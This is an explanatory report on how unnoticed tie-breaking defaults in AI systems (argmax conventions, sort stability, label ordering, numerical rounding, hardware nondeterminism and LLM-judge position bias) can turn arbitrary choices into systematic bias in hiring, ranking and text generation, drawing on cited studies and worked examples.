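# Arbitrary tie-breaking rules as a source of systematic bias in AI decisions

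## What decides when an AI system scores two options the same?

Many AI systems give each option a score and choose the option with the highest one. A recommender scores films, a hiring screen scores applicants, and a language model scores the words it could write next. When two options get the same score, or scores so close that the difference is meaningless, the system still returns one of them. Whatever determines which one is the tie-breaking rule. It is usually a detail that nobody thought of as a decision, such as the order in which a file lists the options. The detail hardly matters in a single case, but software applies it to every tie, and if it keeps favouring the same kind of option, it can produce an unintended bias.

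### From scores to a choice

Systems commonly turn scores into choices in one of two ways. The simpler is to return the option with the highest score, an operation that mathematicians and most numerical libraries call argmax. The other is to sort the options by score and keep the first K, as a search engine does when it shows ten results or a recruiter's tool does when it produces a shortlist.

Suppose a hiring screen scores four applicants, whom its file lists alphabetically.

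| Place in the file | Applicant | Score | Score to one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Bose | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Cole | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Dunn | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Ames and Bose have exactly the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. Cole is in a near-tie with both. Two options are in a near-tie when their scores differ by less than the system's noise, its rounding, or the change in a score when the options appear in a different order. If scoring the same application twice can give results 0.02 apart, a score 0.01 below the others is no evidence that Cole is the weaker applicant. Dunn's score is clearly different from the other three.

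A tie block is a group of options in a ranking that share one score. Ames and Bose form a block of two, and rounding to one decimal adds Cole to make three. (Computers round numbers all the time, which is one reason ties are more common than they sound.) If the recruiter has one interview to give, the tie between Ames and Bose matters because only one of them can get it. With two interviews and unrounded scores, both get in and their tie is harmless, though Cole misses out by a small margin. With two interviews and rounded scores, the cutoff falls within the block, so three applicants compete for two places and one loses out for a reason unrelated to the score.

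The tie-breaking rule is whatever decides between options with equal scores, whether or not anyone chose it. Some teams choose a rule, such as giving a tied place to the earlier application, but far more often it is a default in the software they use.

### Defaults in program code

Much machine-learning code depends on NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. According to the documentation of its argmax function, when several entries share the maximum, "the indices corresponding to the first occurrence are returned". For the documentation's example list, [0, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5], the function returns position 1, counting from zero, which is the first 5. In the hiring screen, it would pick Ames, because A comes before B. The documentation of *torch.argmax* in PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, gives the same rule.

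Programmers have long known about this. Biolab's *Random decisions behind your back* (2012), written by the makers of the data-mining program Orange, complains that most machine-learning systems "always take the first" when candidates tie for first place, and calls this unfair. It also describes a side effect in decision trees, which are models that split the data on one attribute at a time. If two attributes are equally good at a split and the program takes the first, reordering the data's columns can produce a different tree with a different accuracy.

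Label names, like list order, can decide a tie. The VotingClassifier in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, combines several classifiers and gives each case the label with the most votes. When the vote ties, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide explains, it selects the class "based on the ascending sort order" of the labels. In the guide's example, one classifier votes for class 2 and another for class 1, so the VotingClassifier selects class 1. Few people who name labels think of themselves as setting a policy for ties, but the names can change the outcome. If a programmer codes rejection of an applicant as 0 and acceptance as 1, a tie leads to rejection. If the programmer uses the words "accept" and "reject" instead, the same tie leads to acceptance, because a comes before r.

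The nearest-neighbour classifier in the same library labels a new case by finding the k most similar cases in its training data and letting them vote. Suppose k is 5, and the fifth and sixth nearest cases are equally distant but have different labels. Only one of them can vote, and scikit-learn's *KNeighborsClassifier* page warns that "the results will depend on the ordering of the training data". A lender whose file lists repaid loans above defaulted ones could therefore get different answers about some applicants than a lender who had shuffled the same file.

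Sorting can also make list order decide ties. A sort is stable if records with equal keys stay in the order they had before. Dalke and Hettinger explain in *Sorting Techniques* that Python's built-in sort is stable, even in descending order. They call this a "wonderful property", and it is useful to a programmer who wants to list students by grade, and by age within each grade. The programmer can sort by age first and then by grade, and students with the same grade will stay in age order. But stability also means that the data's original order breaks any remaining ties, even if nobody intended it to. For example, if a database returns applicants alphabetically, a stable sort by score leaves applicants with equal scores in alphabetical order.

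Small differences in how a programmer writes the sort can reverse the winner:

| How the program ranks the four applicants | Who comes first |
|---|---|
| Takes the maximum with argmax | Ames |
| Sorts by score in descending order | Ames |
| Sorts by score in ascending order, then reads from the end | Bose |
| Sorts pairs of score and name in descending order | Bose |

In the third row, the stable sort leaves Ames ahead of Bose, and reading the result backwards puts Bose ahead. In the last row, the scores are equal, so Python compares the names, and descending order puts Bose before Ames. All four programs are correct, and a reviewer who tested them on data without ties would see identical results.

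A program that needs only the top few options can skip the full sort and call a top-K function, which may have no fixed rule for ties. NVIDIA's *Top-K* page, which documents a library for the company's graphics chips, gives the example of choosing the top three from the list 10, 8, 8, 8, 6, 5. The 10 takes one place, leaving two places for three 8s. The page describes settings that choose the smaller or larger index, and a faster setting that may return any two of the 8s. The planned default is the smaller index, but the initial release supports only the faster setting. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.topk* similarly warns that the choice among tied elements may vary from one call to the next. Neither library guarantees each tied item an equal chance, so the same item could still be chosen most of the time.

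Upgrading a library or changing hardware can also change which tied option a program selects, even when the model and data stay the same. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6 reported that argmax, given four zeros, returned the last position instead of the first. Another user replied, from memory, that version 1.7 had fixed this. MindSpore, another machine-learning library, has included a note that its argmax may not return the first occurrence on Ascend chips.

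### Equal scores in text generation

A language model also works by scoring and choosing, many times per answer. It writes in tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, each with its own number. At every step it gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

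*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more lopsided when it is low.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-support system that has four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. The decoder, the part of the system that picks the token, can draw at random in those proportions or always take the most probable token, which here is looking up the order. The second method is called greedy decoding, and people use it when they want a run to be repeatable.

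If the logit for escalating the case is also raised to 2.5, looking up and escalating each have a probability of about 0.44, and because their logits are equal, these probabilities stay equal at any temperature. A decoder that draws at random will choose each equally often in the long run. A greedy decoder generally picks one with argmax. The greedy function in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.generate.sampling*, part of the code for the open OLMo language models, consists of a single call to PyTorch's argmax. It selects the token with the lower number, even though a token's number has no bearing on whether a customer's case needs escalating.

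Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting the temperature to zero can change how ties are broken. At any temperature above zero, however low, random drawing splits evenly between tokens tied for the highest score. Software that accepts a setting of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, which typically gives every such tie to the token with the lowest number. People often treat zero as the natural end point of lowering the temperature, because random drawing concentrates on the highest-scoring token as the temperature falls, but this is true only when there is no tie for the highest score.

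In practice, ties can be broken less predictably than the documented rule suggests. In a Hugging Face forum thread whose title begins *When using greedy decoding on a causal LM*, a user described a tie in which tokens 18 and 19 both had a logit of exactly 20.8750. PyTorch's argmax picked 18, but Hugging Face's text-generation function, set to decode greedily, picked 19. The user could find no documentation of the function's tie-breaking rule. This is a single report without a diagnosis, so it is weak evidence about how the function behaves in general. It does show that an engineer who knows only that decoding is greedy may not be able to predict which token will be chosen in a tie.

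The choice also affects later tokens, because the decoder adds the winner to the text and the model uses that text to score every token that follows. In an earlier thread about the same problem, *Why does `generate` in `LlamaForCausalLM` give me slightly lower logits than __call__?*, a user running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had traced a mismatch between two runs to a tie. The runs agreed up to the tie and chose different tokens afterwards. If the tied token is a verdict, such as the letter of the better answer, the token's number decides the verdict, and any explanation the model writes afterwards will follow from it.

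### A lean inside the model

Argmax and sorting act on existing scores, but the order of the options can also affect the scores themselves. In the rest of this report, this matters most for AI judges, which are language models that people use to score or compare the outputs of other AI systems. This practice is often called LLM-as-a-judge. In a typical comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer.

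A language model judging two answers has to read one of them first, and swapping their order generally changes the logits it computes. Many models favour an option because of its place in the list, which researchers call position bias. This bias is called primacy when it favours the first option and recency when it favours the last.

A simplified sum shows how such a lean comes to act as a tie-breaking rule. Say the judge writes A for the answer it read first and B for the other, and let the gap between the two logits be

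*z*(A) − *z*(B) = *q* + *b*,

where *q* is the part that comes from the content, positive if the first answer is better, and *b* is a constant lean towards the first place. Take *b* to be 0.3. If one answer is better by 0.1 and stands first, the gap is 0.4 and it wins. If it stands second, the gap is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, and the worse answer wins because it now stands first. If the better answer is ahead by 1.0, the gaps are 1.3 and −0.7, and it wins in both orders. The place in the list decides whenever the content makes a smaller difference than the lean does. Real models need not add up so neatly, and how far a lean can also overturn a clear preference is a matter for experiment.

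A model can learn in training to lean toward the first of two answers, and the lean can't be identified from the output alone. A logit gap of 0.4 gives the first answer a probability of about 60%, which looks like a mild preference, and the records never show an exact tie. People wrote the tie-breaking rules in program code and in the decoder, so a programmer can look up what argmax does with equal scores and change it by editing a line. The learned lean is undocumented, and it acts like a rule only because it keeps pushing the same way. Measuring it requires testing the particular model with the particular prompt.

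These defaults can add up in one evaluation. Suppose a company wants the best two of four chatbots and has an AI judge compare their answers in pairs. The judge may favour the first answer in close comparisons. If the logits for A and B are exactly equal, the decoder picks the letter whose token has the lower number. A script then sorts the chatbots by wins, and if two tie for second place, it selects the one listed earlier in its configuration file. If that file is in alphabetical order and the script always shows the judge the earlier chatbot's answer first, the same chatbot can gain from its name at more than one stage. The final table would not show this advantage, because it would list only the number of wins.

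## When does an arbitrary rule become a systematic bias?

A tie-breaking rule that favours a chatbot because of its name may give it one extra win in a thousand, or a place in the final two. The size of the advantage is simple to calculate from how many comparisons are close enough for the rule to decide and how often the rule favours the same chatbot.

### A bonus for the first place

Suppose a system compares two options and adds a bonus *d* to the quality of whichever comes first. This is the same constant lean the AI judge had, measured in units of quality. Let *g* be the true quality of the first option minus that of the second. Over many comparisons, *g* is equally likely to take any value between −*D* and *D*, where *D* is larger than *d*, so the better option comes first half the time. The system picks the first option whenever *g* + *d* is above zero.

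As with that lean, order decides the winner whenever the options differ by less than the bonus. This happens when *g* lies between −*d* and *d*, a stretch of length 2*d* in a range of length 2*D*:

share of comparisons that order decides = 2*d* / 2*D* = *d*/*D*.

The loss of quality is much smaller. In half of these comparisons the better option already stands first, and the bonus does no damage. The worse option wins only when *g* lies between −*d* and 0, which has a probability of *d*/(2*D*), and it is then worse by *d*/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

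expected loss per comparison = *d*/(2*D*) × *d*/2 = *d*²/(4*D*).

With *D* = 10 and *d* = 1, order decides 10% of comparisons. The worse option wins in half of these, or 5% of all comparisons. It is worse by 0.5 on average, so the average loss is 0.025 per comparison. A perfect chooser would beat a coin toss by 2.5 on average, so the bonus removes 1% of that gain.

| Bonus *d*, with *D* = 10 | Comparisons that order decides | Average loss | Loss as a share of a perfect chooser's advantage over a coin toss |
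|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.00625 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.025 | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.4 | 16% |

Halving the bonus halves the number of outcomes it changes but cuts the chooser's loss to a quarter. The bonus changes the winner only when the options are close, so the chooser loses little by picking the worse one. If a rule acts only on exact ties, the chooser loses nothing. An applicant who loses a close comparison, however, loses the whole job. Because its own loss is so small, an employer that tracks only the average quality of its recruits is unlikely to notice the rule and has little reason of its own to look for it.

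Real gaps are unlikely to be uniformly distributed. The effect of a small bonus depends on the share of gaps near zero, which will be larger in a shortlist that already excludes weak applicants than in the original pool. Doubling that share would roughly double both the proportion of decisions determined by order and the loss, which would still be small. The model also assumes that the bonus is constant.

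### Who stands first

If first place is assigned at random, each option gains from the bonus for being first about as often as it loses, and the result is noise. The bonus favours a particular group only when position correlates with some trait of the options.

Take 10,000 comparisons, each between an applicant from the north of a country and one from the south. The two groups are equally good, order decides 10% of the comparisons, and the northerner stands first in 80% of all pairs. Quality decides 9,000 comparisons, and each group wins 4,500 of them. Order decides the other 1,000, and the northerners win 800. They finish with 5,300 wins to the southerners' 4,700. In general, if order decides a share *s* of comparisons and a group stands first in a share *p* of pairs, the group wins

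1/2 + *s*(*p* − 1/2)

of the total. The advantage disappears if order never decides or if each group stands first equally often.

The advantage from a fixed rule keeps adding up as comparisons accumulate, while lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. Between equal groups with no such rule, chance would typically move the result about 50 wins either side of 5,000, so a surplus of 300 is far outside the usual range. Over 100 comparisons, the same rule would give an expected score of 53 to 47, but chance typically moves the result by 5, so the rule's effect would be hard to distinguish from luck.

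The chooser's loss stays at 0.025 per comparison whichever group stands first, because the groups are equally good. A common legal test may also miss the problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that US guidance on employment discrimination compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, and calls for scrutiny when the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Here the ratio is 47 to 53, or 0.89, and it would be 45 to 55, or 0.82, even if the northerner stood first in every pair. But if an applicant had to win two comparisons in a row, each with the original 47 to 53 split, about 28% of northerners and 22% of southerners would get through, and the ratio would fall to 0.79.

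Alphabetical order is the most familiar case in which position correlates with a trait. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calculated from 2000 US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of White people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for their classes to start. Position can also correlate with gender, and *Understanding the impact of the alphabetical ordering of names in user interfaces* (2020) warns that alphabetical lists can skew whom users see and may bias whom they choose.

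Sorting people by a trait harms them only if something of value depends on where they are placed. Stinson also describes supervising a mathematics exam in a hall for students with surnames from the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The hall had the same light, desks and paper as the others, so the sorting harmed nobody.

### Bias without a biased designer

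*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) gave an early account of how this happens. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, where unfair means denying someone a good "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". They trace bias to three origins. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build the system, and emergent bias appears when users or circumstances differ from what the designers expected. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers turn a task into a procedure.

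One of their examples of technical bias is a database that matches donated organs with possible recipients. Each screen shows only some of the names. If users tend to choose from the first screen, patients on later screens lose matches for a reason unrelated to medical need. Appearing on the first screen works like the bonus *d*. Whether the same patients lose each time depends on how the database orders the names. If it sorts by surname, a patient called Zhang starts near the end for every organ. If it shuffles the names each time, the choice may still be arbitrary, but the disadvantage moves from patient to patient.

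Another of their examples is a scheduling program that uses the alphabetical order of airline names to break ties between flights that are ready for take-off in the same period.

Correcting the data would not help in such cases. Stinson uses the Toronto classes to argue against the view that algorithmic bias always comes from biased data. The surnames in the school boards' files were already accurate. The boards could instead have changed the procedure or had teachers ready for every class.

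### The same people, many times

An arbitrary rule can disadvantage people who don't belong to any group that discrimination law recognises. *Admission to Selective Schools, Alphabetically* (Jurajda and Münich, 2005) examines 116,479 applications to Czech universities in 1999. The country is ethnically homogeneous, and its surnames carry no marks of old family wealth such as "von". Some admission committees worked from alphabetical lists, and places could run out before the committees reached the last names.

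Jurajda and Münich estimated each applicant's chances at each faculty from national exam scores, their school's record, age and gender, then checked whether surnames made a further difference. For applications in the middle fifth of predicted chances, moving a surname from A to Z lowered the probability of admission by 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points. For applications that were very likely or very unlikely to succeed, the effect was close to zero, as the bonus model predicts. First names, which they included as a check, made no difference.

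The researchers could not observe which faculties used alphabetical lists, so their national estimate averages over those that did and those that did not. One department of Charles University's Philosophical Faculty published a rule that it would admit the top 30 applicants by test score and sort any with equal scores by surname. Across that faculty's 2,962 applications, the estimated drop from A to Z was 3.7 points. The drop was somewhat smaller among marginal cases alone, but still larger than the national figure.

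A drop of two or three points is small for one application, but the same surname goes on every later application. Jurajda and Münich (2014), in *Alphabetical Order Effects in School Admissions*, describe the surname as a lottery ticket "drawn once for life". A new draw for each application would let people's luck even out.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask when such repetition becomes a moral wrong. They first defend the isolated arbitrary decision. Suppose a manager interviews only people who enjoy puns. They argue that calling this arbitrary amounts to saying that another method could serve the company's aims better. An employer may be foolish to pursue its aims badly, but it does not owe it to applicants to pursue them well. Applicants can have other complaints, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise to use certain criteria.

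Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary rule differently when many institutions apply it. An applicant whom one manager rejects over puns can apply to another company. If every company uses the same screening tool, that applicant may lose access to a large part of the job market. Exclusion on this scale does enough harm to need a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman therefore care more about stopping institutions from all applying the same rule than about removing every arbitrary criterion.

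In one of their examples, two hiring models are tied. Ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model finds all of them except Alice, while the other finds all except Juan. The models are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. If every employer happens to adopt the first, Alice gets no interviews.

Software defaults could have a similar effect without a shared vendor. Employers with different models may all keep their files in alphabetical order and use functions that return the first of several equal scores. They would then all favour surnames early in the alphabet when candidates tie.

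In real hiring, rejections can cluster on the same people. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used models from one vendor, pymetrics, that scored applicants on online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. When the researchers simulated every applicant applying for every position, each received at least one recommendation, so some applicants had failed everywhere they applied even though another of the vendor's models would have recommended them. The study does not show that these rejections were arbitrary or that ties caused any of them. It supports the part of Creel and Hellman's argument that depends on facts about the market, which is the claim that rejections are repeated.

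### Is choosing between equals harmless?

A defender of fixed tie-breaking rules can point out that someone has to lose. If Ames and Bose are equally good candidates for one job, the employer does no worse by taking Ames, and Bose has no stronger claim to the job than Ames. A coin toss would also leave one of them without the job.

An arbitrary tie-breaking rule is hard to fault in a single decision. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) similarly argues that in a whole market with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. An applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next. If two employers both rank Ames first and Bose second, and the first hires Ames, the second can hire Bose.

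The objection to a fixed rule is therefore that it keeps choosing the same losers, not that it creates more of them. Suppose an applicant is in ten ties, each with one rival. With a fair coin, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If ties are broken alphabetically and the rival's name always comes earlier, the applicant is certain to lose all ten. The employers do equally well either way, but the fixed rule can still harm the applicant who always loses.

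Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires spreading chances around in hiring. They discuss the philosopher John Broome's principle that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and reply that job candidates are not all equally deserving. That is a reasonable answer when an algorithm can rank the candidates on merit. It is much weaker in a tie, where the employer has no evidence that one claim is stronger. (Equal scores do not prove equal merit, but they give no ground for preferring the earlier surname.)

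They also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people out of work year after year, because a decent one would respond to recent performance and new qualifications. But breaking ties by surname takes neither into account. A new qualification may help an applicant avoid one tie, but the same disadvantage returns in the next.

Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that a lottery is fair because it gives people equal chances when their equal claims cannot all be met. On his account, suspicion that a "natural" lottery is biased can be a reason to prefer one designed for the purpose. The defender could still say that the alphabet is as good as a lottery, since nobody earns a surname, but the surname figures give grounds to suspect bias, and a single draw at birth does not give anyone a fresh chance in each new contest.

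The wrong is more serious when more is at stake and the rule controls more of it. A rule that applies only in close cases cannot keep out an applicant who is clearly better than the rest, so it falls well short of the near-total exclusion that worries Creel and Hellman. It most harms people who are often near the cutoff, where a small disadvantage can decide the outcome. The employer would also struggle to defend the rule to them as a business necessity, because it would lose nothing by choosing the other applicant in a true tie.

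## How often do AI scores tie or nearly tie?

A fixed tie-breaking rule gives one side an advantage that grows with *s*, the share of comparisons that the rule decides. Measured tie rates range from about one in a hundred choices between tokens to two in three comparisons between answers. The highest rates come from AI judges that score each answer separately.

### Judges that use few of the available scores

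In best-of-n selection, a system collects several answers to a prompt, has a judge score each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while Landesberg's reference scores tied in 16.1%. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the judge's top score.

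Landesberg broke these ties at random, and the judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would have made over picking answers blindly. A script using argmax would instead have returned the first tied answer in the list.

The tie rate was high partly because the answers were similar. Three of the four came from the same Llama model, two of them under the same instructions. On three other collections of answers, Landesberg found tie rates of 37.0%, 31.7% and 19.4%. But best-of-n systems often draw all their answers from one model. In a small pilot that did this, with 24 prompts and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 69.4% of pairs tied.

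Coarse scores produced many ties between answers that the judge could often tell apart. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties. The tie rate was 3.9%, compared with 59.8% when the answers were scored separately. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. Asked to compare those answers directly, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large.

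Direct comparison allows position bias because the judge has to read one answer first, and fewer ties do not guarantee better choices. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare every pair among four answers on 100 prompts, it achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 also did worse with direct comparisons, at 68.6% against 79.8%, though on only 40 prompts.

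Breaking ties with extra information can also backfire. Landesberg adjusted the scores of five judges using the length of each answer, so length broke many of the ties. The final choices improved slightly, but length was a poor guide to quality, and the adjusted scores agreed less often with the reference about which of two answers was better.

### Averaging a judge's possible scores

An AI judge that gives an answer 8 out of 9 has usually put some probability on other scores too. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely score, the mode. Suppose the judge puts a probability of 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 9 for one answer, and 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 6 for another. Both answers have a mode of 8, so they tie under greedy decoding, but their means, which weight each score by its probability, are 8.4 and 7.2.

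On a 9-point scale, the mode has only nine possible values, but the mean can fall anywhere from 1 to 9, so two means are much less likely to tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. They also rounded the mean to the nearest whole score, to see whether it still had an advantage when both methods could return only whole numbers.

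| Judge and method | Pairs tied, scale of 1 to 9 | Pairs tied, scale of 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, rounded mean | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most likely score | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded mean | 26% | 7% |

The finer scale did not reduce ties when the method used GPT-4o's most likely score, much as GPT-5 left most of its 0 to 100 scale unused. It reduced ties a great deal when the method used the mean score instead. Where the most likely scores tied, the unrounded mean picked the better answer about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

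This method works less well if the judge reasons in writing before it scores. Written reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one score, so the mean lies close to the mode and adds less. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's scores for single answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.039 with written reasoning and 0.103 without it.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined a finer scale with the mean and counted how often a judge's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Some of the drop may reflect fewer ties, because they also count a pair as a conflict when its scores are equal but the direct comparison has a clear winner. They recommend treating two scores as tied when the gap is below a small tolerance. Averaging often turns an exact tie into a near-tie, and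 a gap of 0.001 between two means may be too small to trust.

Some commercial models do not reveal the probabilities behind their scores, but an evaluator can still ask for several scores and average them. On 500 of Landesberg's prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.

### Scores that become equal through rounding

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so different scores can round to the same value. Many AI systems use 16-bit numbers because they take half the memory of the older 32-bit format, FP32. The two common 16-bit formats are BF16, which covers a wide range of sizes with few digits, and FP16, which covers a narrower range more finely. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0039 apart in BF16, 0.0005 in FP16 and 0.00000006 in FP32.

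Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied how low numerical precision creates ties in search systems that score documents for relevance to a query and sort them. On a benchmark of ten datasets, the top 100 documents for a query had on average 81 different scores in BF16, compared with 95 in FP16 and almost 100 in FP32.

Many of these ties arise in the last step, when a function such as the sigmoid maps the model's raw scores to the range from 0 to 1. BF16 can easily distinguish raw scores of 7 and 7.5, but the sigmoid turns them into about 0.99909 and 0.99945, and BF16 rounds both to 1. The most relevant documents tend to have scores near 1, so rounding creates ties at the top of the list, where order matters most.

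Yang and colleagues propose converting the raw scores to FP32 just before this last step and leaving the rest of the model in 16 bits. This often takes one line of code and adds almost no computing time. They tested it with mean reciprocal rank, a measure that rises when a system puts a relevant document nearer the top. For one small model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, the most and least favourable orderings of tied documents gave results 38.03 points apart on a 100-point scale. Converting the scores cut that gap to 1.21 points.

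The remedy cannot recover differences that rounding erased earlier in the model. On the ten-dataset benchmark, it raised the average number of different scores in the top 100 only from 81 to 84. Yet the range for the same model fell from 17.14 points to 0.79, because the remedy has more effect on the first few documents. In the top ten, the average number of different scores rose from 9.22 to 9.75.

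Rounding also creates ties between the tokens that a language model could write next. Logits are often larger than 1, and BF16 numbers are spaced further apart as they grow, with gaps of 0.125 between 16 and 32. The logit of 20.8750 that two tokens shared in the Hugging Face forum report is a multiple of 0.125, though the tie alone does not prove that rounding caused it.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often the two leading tokens tie across 19 open models and several kinds of text. With BF16 logits, they tied exactly in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, with a median of 1.16%. At the median rate, a 500-token answer would contain about six exact ties, each settled by the decoder's tie-breaking rule.

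### How near-ties change with hardware and server load

Two tokens whose logits differ slightly can swap ranks when the same model runs on different hardware. Computing a logit involves adding many numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with 0.1 and a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Adding the two and then subtracting the large number gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while subtracting the large number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

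Servers usually process requests from several users in one batch. The batch size affects how the graphics chip divides up its additions, which can change the last digits of a logit. The common operations give the same result every time for a given batch size, but that size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user cannot control. The same prompt can therefore get different answers at different times of day, even at a temperature of zero.

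Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers matched.

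The type and number of graphics chips can also change which word a model scores highest. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, a model in BF16 gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of answers diverged across the setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

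The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The test has only 30 problems, so a 9-point difference is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Many answers can differ between setups even when the average score barely changes.

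Two papers from late 2026 measured how small the gap between two scores has to be before rounding can reverse it. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed text alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, the leading token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). Every change occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps. In a separate comparison of number formats, they counted 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

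If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed between the two batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to leave a wider gap between the scores of its top two tokens, which reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. They also found that, for one model, batch size happened to make no difference when the text was 512 tokens long but did at 256, so an engineer who tested only the longer text would have missed the problem.

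In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) switched between BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Across their tests, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs. For one small model, TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics problems gave different outputs, and in 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had been exactly tied in BF16.

### Bias from exact ties, noise from near-ties

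Exact ties are a source of bias when a fixed index settles them, because they go the same way every time. There is usually no reason for the rounding errors that settle near-ties to favour one kind of answer, so they should roughly cancel over many cases.

Du and colleagues' results fit this account. For 19 of 100 problems, whether a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right answer depended on the format. It solved 9 of them only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so its overall accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Compressing a model to save memory also shifts its logits slightly, and Felicio found a similar balance there. Where the top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap in about 50.4% of cases.

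The noise can still favour one option in a near-tie. The split in the Feynman test was 992 to 8, and a company that always uses the same chips and batch size may get the same winner in a particular near-tie every time. This adds up to a bias only if the errors favour the same kind of option across different cases.

Rounding can also contribute to bias by turning near-ties into exact ties, which a fixed rule then decides. Suppose an AI judge compares equally good answers by writing A or B, the two letters tie in 1.16% of verdicts, and A always wins ties. If the other verdicts split evenly, A wins 50.6% overall. Now suppose the judge scores each answer separately, the scores tie in 66.5% of pairs, and a script always gives ties to the chatbot listed first. If the other comparisons again split evenly, that chatbot wins 83% overall. At these rates, coarse scoring can therefore cause much more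 bias than rounding between tokens.

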